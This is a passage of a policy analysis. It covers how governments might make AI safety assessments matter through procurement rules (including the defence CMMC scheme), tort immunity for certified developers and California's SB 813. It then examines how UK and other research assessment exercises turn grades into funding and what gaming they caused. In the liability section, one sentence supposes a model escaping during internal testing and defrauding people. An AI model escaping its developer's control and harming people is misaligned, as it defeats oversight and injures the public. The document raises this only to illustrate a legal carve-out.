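Reformers have long seen government purchasing as a way to influence developers without creating a new regulator. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) recommended that federal contracts require AI and cloud companies to follow good practice on frontier models. This included risk assessments before training and release, strong cybersecurity, and independent internal audit teams, though such teams would not provide external assessment. Including cloud companies was shrewd, because a company with little interest in selling the government its model may still want to sell it computing services.

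The US defence department has gone much further on cybersecurity. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) makes a company's eligibility for a contract depend on how well it protects government information. There are three levels, which Fenwick's *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements* sets out:

1. Companies that handle only basic contract information assess themselves. The department expected 64% of all CMMC requirements to be at this level.
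2. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet a stricter standard. This level would account for about 36% of requirements, and in most cases an accredited outside assessor would do the checking.
3. Companies that work on critical national security programmes face an assessment by the government itself. This level would account for less than 1%.

A company that narrowly misses the standard at either of the two higher levels can hold a conditional status for up to 180 days while it carries out an approved plan to fix the gaps, so the department need not lose a supplier over a minor failure.

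When CMMC requires outside assessors, it has all four parts of a condition, and few proposals for AI are as complete. The US Defense Department recognises the assessors, the standard for the middle level is a set of 110 published security controls, the result is a status at a stated level, and a company without the required status cannot win the contract.

But outside assessment has not become a general requirement. The department introduced CMMC in 2020, reviewed and simplified it in 2021, and spent most of the next three years writing regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. Self-assessment began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Outside assessment was due to follow on 10 November 2026, but the department suspended that phase on 13 July and ordered a 60-day review. The suspension was still in force when SecurityInfoWatch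 published *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* on 31 August 2026.

Lawyers disagree about how complete the suspension is. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, write that the department can still demand an outside assessment at its discretion. The law firm Troutman (2026) says officials may specify only self-assessments for now. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* supports Troutman's reading, citing a memorandum to programme managers that rules out new outside assessments during the review.

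The department's main reason for the suspension was cost. It argued that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The figures in Fuentes and colleagues only partly support the suspension as a remedy. By the department's estimates, an outside assessment costs about $105,000, while meeting the security standard costs a small business $148,200 in the first year and a larger one $543,400. Companies must still meet the standard, so the suspension saves them only the cost of the assessment, which is about 41% of the combined bill for the small business and 16% for the larger one.

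A frontier developer could not plausibly make the same complaint. An assessment a hundred times as expensive as CMMC's would cost about $10 million, or 0.05% of the market leader's revenue in the earlier example. The greater difficulty is that a government may have only a handful of frontier developers to buy from. Refusing to buy from one that fails its assessment would hurt the department that wanted the model, and officials under pressure to adopt AI quickly would look for a way round the rule. The defence department gave speed as one of its reasons for suspending CMMC, even though it has far more suppliers to choose from than a government buying frontier models would.

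The department can still enforce the standard because a senior official at each contractor must certify compliance every year. Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false certification can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, even if it was only reckless about the truth. Employees who report the fraud can share in the money recovered. Fuentes and colleagues mention one company that paid $4.6 million to settle claims over inflated security scores. They argue that suspending outside assessments increases contractors' legal risk, because a company that passed one would have had independent evidence of its honesty.

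Governments could likewise have an AI developer's chief executive certify that the company followed its own safety framework. This would cost little and give staff a reason to report lies, but it would not reveal honest mistakes or a weak framework. Outside assessors may also find problems they weren't asked to look for. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that CMMC assessors had been finding previously unknown breaches of export controls.

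In June 2026 the council that writes federal procurement rules updated a proposal to extend similar cybersecurity controls to sensitive information under all federal contracts. This would help protect government data, and perhaps model weights where they count as such data. But a developer could meet all these controls and still sell a model that helps people make weapons.

### Legal protection as a reward

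Tort law lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them or damaged their property. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. Limiting such claims against developers that pass an assessment would cost the treasury nothing and could matter a great deal to a large company.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worked out one version in detail:

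1. A government commission licenses several private oversight bodies, which must be technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and ask it for certification. The body sets standards for safety and security and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
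4. The developer loses this immunity if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the oversight body withdraws its certificate for breaking the standards.
5. The commission regularly audits the oversight bodies and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently.

The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people, the victims could still sue. This limit is sensible because the developer has more control over its own tests than over its customers. Ball also leaves other laws in place, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

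He compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply, whose owners are not normally liable for crimes that customers commit with them. He argues that a general-purpose model can do so many things that almost any misuse might count as foreseeable, and that judges and juries would end up writing safety standards case by case. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an electricity company cannot easily tell whether a customer is using power to commit a crime, whereas an AI developer can monitor how people use a model and train it to refuse some requests. But his complaint about courts has some force, since lawsuits usually come after the harm and few reach a judgment that could guide other developers.

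A certificate that confers legal immunity could be worth much more to a large developer than a grant. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that misuse of its model leads to a $10 billion award against it. If the developer can afford to pay, immunity is worth $100 million a year on average. A small laboratory with $50 million in assets might face the same claim, but it can lose only what it has, so immunity is worth $500,000 a year to it. The 1% figure is invented, and a developer that expects to win in court would value immunity less. Still, unlike grants, which have more influence on small developers, immunity has the most influence on large ones, which most need assessing.

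If the developer should not have been certified, the hospital could still sue the criminal, but it might never find him, or he might have no money. To win against the developer, it would have to prove something as serious as gross negligence. Ball suggests that legislators could limit full immunity to smaller harms, such as incidents causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, developers could have no protection, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. He accepts that weaker protection might lead some companies not to take part.

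Ball also tries to stop developers from choosing the most lenient oversight body. If the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses its immunity, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation. It would work less well if most of the industry chose the same body, because revoking that licence would expose nearly every large developer to lawsuits at once. The commission might prefer to overlook the body's negligence.

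### California's SB 813

Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, was the source of California's SB 813, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The bill began with a strong reward for certification, and legislators weakened it step by step, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The hospital's lawsuit would have gone differently under each one:

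- In an early version, certification was a defence. The developer could escape liability by showing that its model had a valid certificate when the hospital suffered the harm.
- A later version created a presumption of reasonable care. The hospital could still win, but it would have to prove that the developer had been careless.
- In the final law, an audit is only a piece of evidence, and the court decides how much it matters.

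Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law creates a state credential for "independent verification organisations", which are AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing methods for doing so. A state agency will set the criteria and decide when to suspend or withdraw the credential. A companion law, AB 1405, makes AI auditors register with the state. No developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

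The law is much clearer about who can be a verifier than about what a verifier must do. A company that wanted an audit would hire a verifier to examine the company's controls for complying with state law. Every year the verifier must tell the agency and the legislature about its methods, any relevant changes in its funding or governance, and any changes to the information in its application, but it does not have to report what it found at the companies it audited. An earlier version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis, but neither is in the final law.

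Under the one-sentence provision on lawsuits, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Read literally, this concerns the existence of the audit and not its result, so a developer could cite an audit whether its report was excellent or terrible. The provision also does not require a credentialed verifier to have done the audit, and no one can rely on it until officials have identified a standard.

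A law firm writing on Mondaq says the provision's meaning is unclear but suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. In the hospital's case, that would probably depend on the audit report. If the auditor had warned the developer about the weakness the criminal exploited, the hospital's lawyers would want the jury to see the warning. A developer that expects bad findings may therefore decide it is safer not to have an audit. SB 813 will appeal most to companies already confident in their safeguards, and it gives careless ones little reason to be audited.

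On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought the deadline for the verifiers' criteria forward from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. According to Mondaq, he also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier developers' offices and having them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The state would learn far more from such checks than from an audit that a developer can choose to avoid. To make them a full condition, California would still have to decide what a developer loses when the verifier finds that its safeguards do not work.

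## How research assessment exercises turn grades into funding

English universities have known for decades how much money a bad assessment loses them, because the funder publishes the formula for quality-related research (QR) funding. The arrangement has the four parts of a condition: an assessor (expert panels), a standard (the panels' published criteria), a result (the grades) and a consequence (a larger or smaller share of a public budget).

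Britain held its first exercise in 1986. Later rounds were called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), which the Research Excellence Framework (REF) replaced in 2014. Up to 2001, panels gave each department a single grade, so a department that narrowly missed a higher grade could lose a whole step of funding. Since 2008, panels have reported the share of work that reached each level, so borderline judgements now affect funding much less. The grades from REF 2021 still determine what universities receive as they prepare for REF 2029.

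### What universities submit

A university makes a separate submission for each of 34 subject areas in which it employs researchers. These areas often match departments, and it is simplest to think of them that way. Under the final rules from REF 2029 (2025), the team that runs the next exercise, a submission has three elements:

- research outputs, which are mostly publications, from January 2021 to December 2028;
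- impact case studies, which describe benefits outside academia between August 2020 and July 2028 and may draw on research from as far back as 2008;
- statements about strategy, people and the research environment, along with figures on research income and doctoral degrees.

According to REF 2029's *Section 3* (2025), officials will take the size of each department from national staff records, not from lists sent in by universities. They will average it over two academic years and count only contracts that carry significant responsibility for research. Each university needs an approved code of practice for deciding which contracts qualify. A department must submit 2.5 outputs for every full-time post, so one with 50 such posts submits 125. It can choose its best work, even if some staff contribute nothing. But the university will have to address any case where more than five outputs depend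 on the same link to it, usually one person's job.

### How the panels grade

An expert sub-panel reads the submissions in each subject, and four main panels keep the standards consistent across related subjects. More than 1,000 assessors take part, including international members and people who use research outside universities, according to UKRI's *QR funding and the REF*. (UKRI is UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.)

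The scale has five levels. REF 2014 defined four-star work as "world-leading in terms of originality, significance and rigour", and three-star work as internationally excellent but short of the highest standard. Two-star work has international recognition and one-star work national recognition. Anything weaker, or ineligible, is unclassified. The panels grade each element separately and then combine the results, with weights that have shifted away from publications:

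| | REF 2014 | REF 2021 | REF 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Impact | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Environment | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Suppose in 2021 the panel judged 40% of a department's outputs, 50% of its impact and 25% of its environment to be four-star. Its overall four-star share would be 0.6 × 40 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.15 × 25, or about 40%.

An earlier plan for the 2029 weights, which REF 2029 set out beside its replacement in December 2025, gave outputs only 50% and a new element called "people, culture and environment" 25%. The science minister, Lord Vallance, paused the exercise in September 2025. When it resumed, REF 2029 announced that the funding bodies had cut the new element to 20% and added "strategy" to the front of its name. Three-fifths of the element will come from one statement about the whole university, so 12% of each department's result will depend on a statement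 it shares with every other department there.

Universities must submit by noon on 24 November 2028. The panels will work through 2029 and publish their results in December. Universities cannot appeal the results, which will affect funding from the academic year 2030–31. A department that did badly in 2021 will therefore wait most of a decade before better work can earn it more money.

### From grades to money

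Each of the four UK nations has its own rules for converting grades into funding. In England, Research England, a part of UKRI, does the conversion. Research England (2026) has budgeted £2,024 million for QR funding in 2026–27, up from £1,987 million the year before. The largest part, £1,327 million of mainstream QR, depends directly on grades. Another £350 million supports the supervision of doctoral students and depends on grades less strongly. Together, these two parts make up about 83% of QR funding. Most of the remainder depends on the income that universities earn from charities and businesses.

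UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* gives the calculation for mainstream QR:

1. Research England splits the budget into fixed pots. Outputs get 60%, impact 25% and environment 15%, and each of these is divided between the four main panels in proportions that date from REF 2014.
2. For each department and each element, it works out a quality score: four times the share of work at four stars, plus the share at three stars. Work at two stars or below earns nothing.
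3. It multiplies the score by the number of full-time staff and by a cost weight, which is 1.6 for laboratory and clinical subjects, 1.3 for intermediate ones and 1.0 for the rest. Universities in inner London get a further 12%, and those in outer London 8%.
4. It shares out each pot in proportion to the resulting points.

Each panel's pot of money is fixed, so history departments that improve their grades can take money from other departments under the arts and humanities panel, but not from physics. For the same reason, a high cost weight helps a department only against cheaper subjects in its own panel.

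Research England's *How we fund higher education providers* explains that universities may spend this money largely as they choose on research and related activities, and need not follow the funding formula when they set their own budgets. A chemistry department can therefore earn a large sum for its university and receive little of it.

### What a better grade is worth

Take a laboratory department with 50 staff, outside London, with 40% of its work at four stars and 40% at three. To keep the sum short, assume the same grades for outputs, impact and environment, though Research England does the calculation separately for each. The department earns

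50 × (0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) × 1.6 = 160 points.

If it moves 5% of its work from three stars to four, it earns

50 × (0.45 × 4 + 0.35 × 1) × 1.6 = 172 points,

a rise of 7.5%. To gain as much by growing, with its grades unchanged, it would have to add 3.75 staff. Moving 5% of its work from two stars to three would add only 4 points, or 2.5%, and moving work from one star to two would add none. A university that wants more money will therefore put its effort into work that is already close to the top, and has no financial reason under this formula to help its weakest researchers become merely competent.

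For the doctoral supervision fund, the quality score is instead the share of work rated three or four stars, out of all work rated two stars or above. If the rest of the department's work is rated two stars, its score is 0.8 both before and after the improvement, so the extra four-star work brings it no more money from this fund.

The value of a point in pounds isn't known in advance, because it depends on every department's results. Suppose a pot holds £10 million and the departments sharing it have 10,000 points in total. Each point is worth £1,000, so the department with 160 points receives £160,000. If it alone improves to 172 points, it receives about £171,800. But if every department improves by 7.5%, the total rises to 10,750 points, the value of each point falls to about £930, and the department again receives £160,000. The government can therefore cap its spending however much grades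 improve, but a university whose results stay the same while others improve loses funding.

Panels grade the work, but the funder decides how much money each grade earns and can change those amounts between exercises. Two-star work earned money at first after the 2008 exercise, but by 2012 the English funding body had reduced its weight to zero without any panel revising a grade. Setting the weights gives officials a lot of power over universities as a group but much less over any particular university, since every change applies to all of them.

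The weights may soon change again. They stayed the same for 2026–27, but Research England is reviewing its research funding until 2030. Christopher Smith, the government's choice to lead the body from January 2027, told MPs he expects a simpler formula to take over as soon as the REF 2029 results are out, according to Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*. Universities do not yet know how much funding their 2029 grades will bring, though they already know exactly how panels will grade them.

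### Adding a minimum standard

England has no pass mark, so a slightly worse profile means slightly less money, all the way down to nothing. Wales uses the same weights of 4 and 1, but its funding body, Medr, adds two thresholds (Medr, 2024). A department must have at least three full-time staff with classified work, and its staff numbers multiplied by its quality score must come to at least 5.5. The department of 50 in the example scores 100 and passes. A department of three with the same grades scores 6 and also passes, but if only 30% of its work were at four stars, it would score 4.8 and receive nothing from the main allocation. The panel's judgement of a few articles can therefore decide whether a small department receives this money.

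During the pause in REF 2029 in 2025, Research England said it would also explore making baseline performance in research culture (how a university treats and supports its researchers) a condition of funding, according to Innovate UK's *New programme of work during the pause in REF 2029*. A university below the baseline could then have lost money even if its publications were excellent. In November 2026, Research England made a vaguer promise to align policy, funding and assessment on research culture, and announced the closure of a separate fund for it, according to Innovate UK's *Research England confirms university funding changes from 2027-28*.

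### Counting, citations and grading individuals

Australia has tried to rely less on expert judgement. Its formula for research grants used to count publications, along with research income and research students. An article in an obscure journal earned as much as one in *Nature*. The government dropped publications from the formula in 2017, after a review that wanted simpler grants and more reward for work with industry. A separate exercise graded the quality of research from 2010, with little money attached. The government ended it in 2023, after another review criticised the workload it created for universities. That review also advised against replacing it with statistics alone, because they can mislead when no expert interprets them.

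Norway tried to correct for the weakness of simple counting. From the mid-2000s it sorted journals and publishers into two levels, with about a fifth of each field's publications in the higher one. An article earned one point at the lower level and three at the higher. Academics chose which journals belonged in the higher level, but nobody read individual articles to score them, so a poor article in a higher-level journal still earned three points. Denmark introduced a similar system a few years later and abandoned it at the end of 2021. In 2023 Norway's government announced that it would remove publications from the funding formula, as part of a reform to simplify it and give institutions more freedom.

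Italy combined citations with peer review in its exercises for 2004–2010 and 2011–2014. In the sciences, if an article's citation count and its journal's standing were both high or both low, the grade followed almost automatically. If they conflicted, the article went to reviewers. This saved expert time for the difficult cases, but it relied on the assumption that a much-cited article in a prominent journal must be good. In the humanities, reviewers judged nearly everything. From the 2015–2019 exercise, Italy made expert review the rule in the sciences too, with citations as supporting information.

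New Zealand went furthest in grading individual researchers. From 2003, researchers submitted portfolios, and panels gave each person an A, B, C or R. An A earned the researcher's employer five times as much funding as a C, and an R earned nothing, so employers had a strong financial reason to consider grades when hiring or promoting. The government cancelled the round due in 2026 while it reviewed the system, and in 2025 it announced a replacement fund with simpler measures. Earlier British exercises tied a set number of outputs to each named researcher, but REF 2029 has removed that link.

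### Poland: a grade that works as a licence

Poland gives each discipline at each university a category of A+, A, B+, B or C. The category affects funding, as in the other countries. Under the higher-education law of 2018, a university also needs at least a B+ in a discipline to award doctorates in it, and it can lose that right if the discipline falls to B.

Most of the Polish scale works like English QR funding, with a better category bringing more money. The boundary between B+ and B works like a licence that comes up for renewal at every assessment. A university that loses this licence cannot make up for it with money from elsewhere, as a rich one could after losing a grant, so errors are more serious. The REF's lack of appeals is defensible partly because a harsh grade in England costs a department some income but leaves it free to carry on. In Poland, the minister formally awards the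 category, and a university can ask for reconsideration.

The minister also controls part of the standard. Publications earn points according to an official list of journals. In 2021, the last year of the assessment period, the minister added journals and raised scores beyond what the expert evaluation committee had recommended. Universities had already published most of the work that the new scores would apply to.

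## What research assessment exercises did to universities

A university whose funding depends on grades can respond by doing better research or by getting better grades for research it would have done anyway. It is hard to tell how much of each has happened, because a national exercise covers nearly every university at once and leaves few for comparison. Economists have instead compared British universities with American ones, years just before a deadline with other years, and hiring under old rules with hiring under new ones. These comparisons give some evidence about cause, while most other studies report correlations or surveys of academics.

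### British universities and their American twins

In *Performance-based research funding*, Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues (2023) made what they describe as the first causal estimate of whether the REF achieved its aims. They studied economics and business, and estimated what changed when REF 2014 replaced the RAE and the financial incentives became steeper. Because Britain already had the RAE, they did not compare assessment with no assessment.

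The method, called synthetic control, compares each British university with a weighted average of American ones that had a similar publication record. Suppose that from 2001 to 2008 an average weighted 60% to one American university and 40% to another almost matched a British university's record. If the British university then publishes 80 articles in 2013 and the weighted average is 72, the estimated effect of the REF for that year is eight articles.

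The study covered 81 British universities, excluding those that averaged fewer than ten articles a year. The American pool began with 121 universities, chosen for their strong economics departments or business schools. None of them faced an assessment of this kind. The researchers ran the matching repeatedly, each time discarding American universities that had contributed to no twin, until 19 remained. British universities with closely matched twins got more weight in the overall average. To see how large an effect could arise by chance, the researchers ran the same procedure on American universities as if the REF had applied to them.

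| Measure | Total effect per university, 2009–2014 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | +41.4 | Yes |
| Articles in top journals | +10.9 | Not overall, but positive and significant in 2013 and 2014 |
| Articles per author | +0.05 | No |
| Top-journal articles per author | +0.56 | No |

The first figure amounts to about seven extra articles a year, compared with about 69 published by the average university in the sample. Nearly half of the gain came in 2014. Output per author did not measurably change, so Banal-Estañol and colleagues conclude that universities responded mainly by employing more researchers, not by helping existing researchers publish more or better. Employing more researchers can still produce more knowledge, but it would disappoint a government that wanted each researcher to become more productive.

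The study has two strengths that much of this literature lacks. It counts everything a university's authors published in the journals it covers, so a university could not improve its result by choosing what to submit. It also accounts for the worldwide growth in academic publishing, which happened at the American universities too.

The study cannot account for changes that affected only Britain. From 2012 English universities could charge most new students up to £9,000 a year, nearly three times the previous limit. Business schools recruit many students, so higher fees could have paid for some of the extra staff. The estimated gain in articles is also concentrated in 2012 to 2014, so the study can't separate the effect of research assessment from that of higher fees.

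The size of the effect also depends on the method. As a check, Banal-Estañol and colleagues compared the average change in the two countries, a simpler method that puts the gain at about 21 articles a year, three times the main estimate. It assumes that British and American universities would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which the researchers say does not hold for all their measures. Both methods show that output rose, but only the main one shows a large increase in the share of business articles that appeared in top journals, while the simpler one shows none.

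Studies of whole countries are less encouraging. Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019), as summarised by Banal-Estañol and colleagues, covered 31 countries and found that performance-based funding raised the number of publications only temporarily, with some effect on citations. Wang and Hicks (2013) found three sudden changes in 30 years of British publication data, and could relate only one to an assessment exercise, that of 1989. However, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) found that after countries introduced publication incentives, their researchers submitted more papers to the journal *Science* and published more in it.

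Total spending may matter more than how a country divides it. Sandström and Van den Besselaar report in *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science* that differences in overall funding account for nearly 70% of the variation between countries in highly cited research. This is a correlation, and assessment may matter too. The remaining variation, roughly 30%, includes any effects of performance-based funding, competition for grants, university independence and all other differences between countries.

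### Australia's disputed formula

For years, Australia's old funding formula was the standard warning about paying universities for publications. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that the country's share of papers in a major citation index had risen by 25% in a decade, although observers had expected output to fall. Meanwhile, Australia's citation impact had dropped from sixth place among 11 rich countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening. Butler attributed the extra papers to the formula, and many readers concluded that it had also lowered their quality.

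According to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, publications were added to the funding formula in 1995, and each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061 to a university from then until 2000. Researchers quickly worked this out. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* also places the first payments in the mid-1990s. The fall from sixth place to tenth was over by then, so the formula cannot have caused it, unless researchers began to react several years before the payments started. The formula could have contributed to the later widening of the gap.

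van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*, repeated Butler's analysis with longer series of data. They conclude that her main claims are wrong, including the claim that the policy led researchers to publish more papers of lower quality and so reduced the total impact of Australian research. Both sides rely on national trends, with no group of Australian universities that escaped the formula. That makes it hard to show that the formula did harm, and equally hard to show that it did good.

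Banal-Estañol and colleagues report that Bloch and Schneider (2016) found individual researchers published more papers, with more co-authors on each, under Norway's two-level formula. Another article claimed that the Norwegian model had performed better than the Australian one because it took quality into account. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives*, a short reply in the same journal, argues that the article's evidence contradicts this claim. The evidence from these two countries does not settle whether rewarding quality works better than rewarding quantity.

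### The rush before a deadline

*Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, 2023) tested whether assessment deadlines change what researchers publish, using 3,597,272 publications by British researchers. Work published just before a deadline received substantially fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of how often other work cites a journal's articles). Both trends reversed abruptly after the deadline.

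An earlier version of the research was easier to criticise because it used only the publications that universities had chosen to submit, about 191,000 for REF 2014 and 212,000 for the exercise before it. Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’* (2018) reports the results as 35% more publications ahead of the deadline, with 12% fewer citations. But by 2013 a university knew which of its 2008 papers had become influential and could only guess which of its newest papers would. The older papers it submitted would therefore have more citations even if the quality of its research had never changed.

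The 2023 study is much less open to this objection, because universities cannot have picked most of its 3.6 million publications for submission. The shorter time that recent papers have had to gather citations also cannot explain a sudden reversal. The timing suggests that the deadlines caused it. Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* reports that the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside Britain, which also suggests that the deadlines were responsible.

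It is less clear how much research suffered. Suppose a scientist has a modest paper nearly ready and an ambitious one half finished. She might hurry the modest paper out in December and publish the ambitious one the following year, in which case the REF would have changed only the timing, by a few months. Average quality would dip before the deadline and recover after it. Research suffers if she gives up the ambitious project because it won't be ready in time. Groen-Xu and colleagues say that deadlines are "likely" to discourage investment in quality and long-term topics, and the pattern doesn't support a much stronger claim. Groen-Xu expects little effect in fast-moving fields such as computer science, and a much larger one where a project takes longer than the assessment period.

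The results do not fully match those for economics and business, where the number of articles in top journals rose in 2013 and 2014, around the deadline. A rush to meet the deadline should have produced weaker work. Both studies could be right, because they used different fields, measures and comparisons. Economics articles also take unusually long to appear in print after submission, so some of the work published in 2014 must have been finished well before the deadline.

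### Hiring professors before the count

Universities could raise their grades quickly by hiring researchers who had already published strong work. Before REF 2021, a researcher's publications counted entirely for whichever university employed her on a fixed census date. A university could recruit a leading researcher a few months before that date and claim years of work it had not supported, while her previous university got no credit for it.

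*Institutional ‘gaming’ involving staff turnover during recent research evaluation exercises* (Harris, Mate-Sanchez-Val and Ruiz Marín, 2024) looks for such gaming in national staff records from 2004–05 to 2019–20. It focuses on full professors in the Russell Group, 24 research-intensive universities, because the hiring cycle was strongest there. The study sorts the professors each year into four groups: new to British universities, arriving from another British university, leaving, and staying. It then estimates how the chance of being in each group changed from year to year, allowing for age, salary, discipline, type of contract and other characteristics.

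In an average year, 2.4% of these professors were new to the system. The chance of being new fell by 4.8 percentage points in the two years around the census date for the 2008 exercise, and by 2.7 points around the one for REF 2014. Moves between universities also fell, and departures rose. Before each date, universities had hired more professors and lost fewer. Hiring did not increase in this way before the REF 2021 census date in July 2020.

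The rules had changed in the meantime, largely because of a review of the REF that the economist Lord Stern carried out for the government in 2016. Harris and colleagues list several changes that could have made late hiring less attractive:

- A researcher's old university could now claim the work she did there, as well as her new one.
- Universities no longer submitted four publications for most researchers. They submitted an average of 2.5, with at least one and at most five from each person.
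- Staff on contracts of between 20% and 29% of full time needed a statement, with evidence, that they had a substantial connection to the university.
- Impact case studies, which stayed with the university where the research took place, counted for more of the result.

The first change mainly protected the university that lost the researcher, though it gets most of the credit for ending the hiring cycle. The university that hired her could still use her publications, but the second change reduced what it gained from them. A department that could submit up to five papers from its best people and only one from its weakest already had plenty of strong work, so a newcomer's papers replaced better ones than before. Partly because departments could select papers this way, the share of four-star publications rose from 22.9% in 2014 to 36.3% in 2021, which lowered the value of each.

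Harris and colleagues estimate what this meant in business and management. The funding figures below are for adding one full-time professor whose publications all earn four stars. The cost is the median for professors who had moved from another British university.

| First year of funding | Extra QR funding a year | Cost of the professor a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | £43,208 | £89,790 |
| 2016–17 | £43,264 | £116,550 |
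| 2022–23 | £23,946 | £108,240 |

Since the professor always cost more in a year than she brought in, Harris and colleagues infer that universities were also hiring for reputation. Hicks (2012) reviewed 14 national systems and similarly concluded that much of their influence came from competition for prestige. But the yearly comparison understates the financial return on a short appointment. A professor who arrived a year before the 2013 census date and left soon after it would have cost about £117,000, while her university would have received an extra £43,000 a year for at least five years, or £216,000 in total. On the 2022–23 figures, the same appointment would cost £108,000 and bring in about £120,000 over five years, a profit of only about £12,000.

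The timing fits the rule changes, but Harris and colleagues leave the cause open and call for further research. The 2016 vote to leave the European Union may also have put off foreign professors, and the pandemic disrupted the last few months before the census date. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because in earlier cycles hiring had begun to rise years before the census date.

Late hiring is partly a trick, but it can also improve research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) found that when a department of evolutionary biology hired a star, colleagues in related areas became more productive and later recruits were better. This benefit depends on the star working there, so professors on one-day-a-week contracts, some of them past the usual retirement age, are less likely to provide it.

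*Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers* (Harris and colleagues, RAND Europe, 2021) reports that half of those who answered said the REF had greatly increased game-playing. No other influence on the survey's list scored as high, and the answers were similar across disciplines and career stages. A survey cannot establish what universities did, but respondents may have been thinking of forms of game-playing other than hiring.

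### Leaving people out

One of those games was to submit only the strongest staff. Suppose a department has ten researchers, six whose publications all deserve four stars and four whose publications all deserve two. Its average grade rises from 3.2 to the maximum of 4 if it leaves out the weaker four, even though the research is the same.

Under the funding formula that later applied, a department that left out staff with two-star work would have gained no money for its publications, because two-star work earns nothing. It might have lost money, because the payments for impact and environment grow with the number of staff submitted. But it would have gained a higher place in the league tables, which newspapers and applicants read. Many Russell Group universities left staff out in 2008, and in 2014 universities were more likely to exclude people whose work they expected to fall below a certain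 grade, according to Harris and colleagues.

REF 2021 required universities to include everyone with significant responsibility for research. Critics feared that universities would move weaker researchers to teaching-only contracts to avoid including them. Harris and colleagues found that few academics moved to such contracts and that more moved in the other direction. Their data could miss changes at particular universities or departments, because the data end in 2020 and do not show whom each university submitted.

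Universities could also choose which panel assessed their work. Between 1992 and 2014, the number that submitted to the economics panel fell from 60 to 28. Many sent their economists' work to the business panel instead, which some academics thought was more generous. Banal-Estañol and colleagues compared the universities that had switched since 2008 with those that had stayed. Those that stayed gained about 85 articles each over six years relative to their American twins, while those that left gained none, and the share of their economics articles in top journals fell. This is weak evidence that leaving caused the difference, because only six universities left, they had the lowest scores on the economics panel in 2008, and nobody knows exactly when they decided to leave.

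### Narrower research

Critics also argue that assessment pushes researchers towards whatever assessors find easy to recognise. Marques, Powell and colleagues (2017) examined British education research submissions from 1986 to 2014 and described a shift from other formats to journal articles. An education researcher who might once have written a book for teachers had more reason to write for other academics. But the submissions include only the work universities chose to show the panels, and journal articles became more important in many fields and countries over the same period.

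The evidence in economics is mixed. Lee, Pham and Gu (2013) blamed the exercises for driving out economists who work outside the mainstream. Guizzo, Walker and colleagues (2021) reported that the REF had changed what academic macroeconomists worked on and where they published, with the largest effects on women, junior staff and those at less prestigious universities. Banal-Estañol and colleagues tested whether the exercises had pushed economists toward business topics and found no sign that they had. The share of articles in economics journals fell in Britain, but by about as much in the United States. They counted articles by journal, not by school of thought, so their result doesn't contradict Lee, Pham and Gu's claim.

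When assessors use citations, researchers can directly influence the counts. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) compared the share of each country's citations that came from its own researchers, across a group of rich countries from 2000 to 2016. Italy's share rose markedly after new national rules tied academic careers to citation measures in 2011, and became the highest in the group. Baccini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Italian academics cited themselves and each other strategically.

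National totals do not show why a country's researchers cite each other more. The reason may be innocent, for example that they have begun to work on similar problems, and this is hard to tell from a citation club without data on individual authors. The 2011 rules also governed the promotion of individuals, and may have had a stronger effect than university funding would, since an academic who needs a few more citations to qualify as a professor gains personally from each one. The study is therefore better evidence about assessing people by citations than about funding universities by grades.

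Italian universities had a financial reason to care about research assessment. About 30% of their main state grant depends on performance, and research quality determines 60% of that part, according to *Modeling within-department homogeneity in research quality rankings* (2026). About 18% of the grant therefore depends on research quality.

### Who received the money

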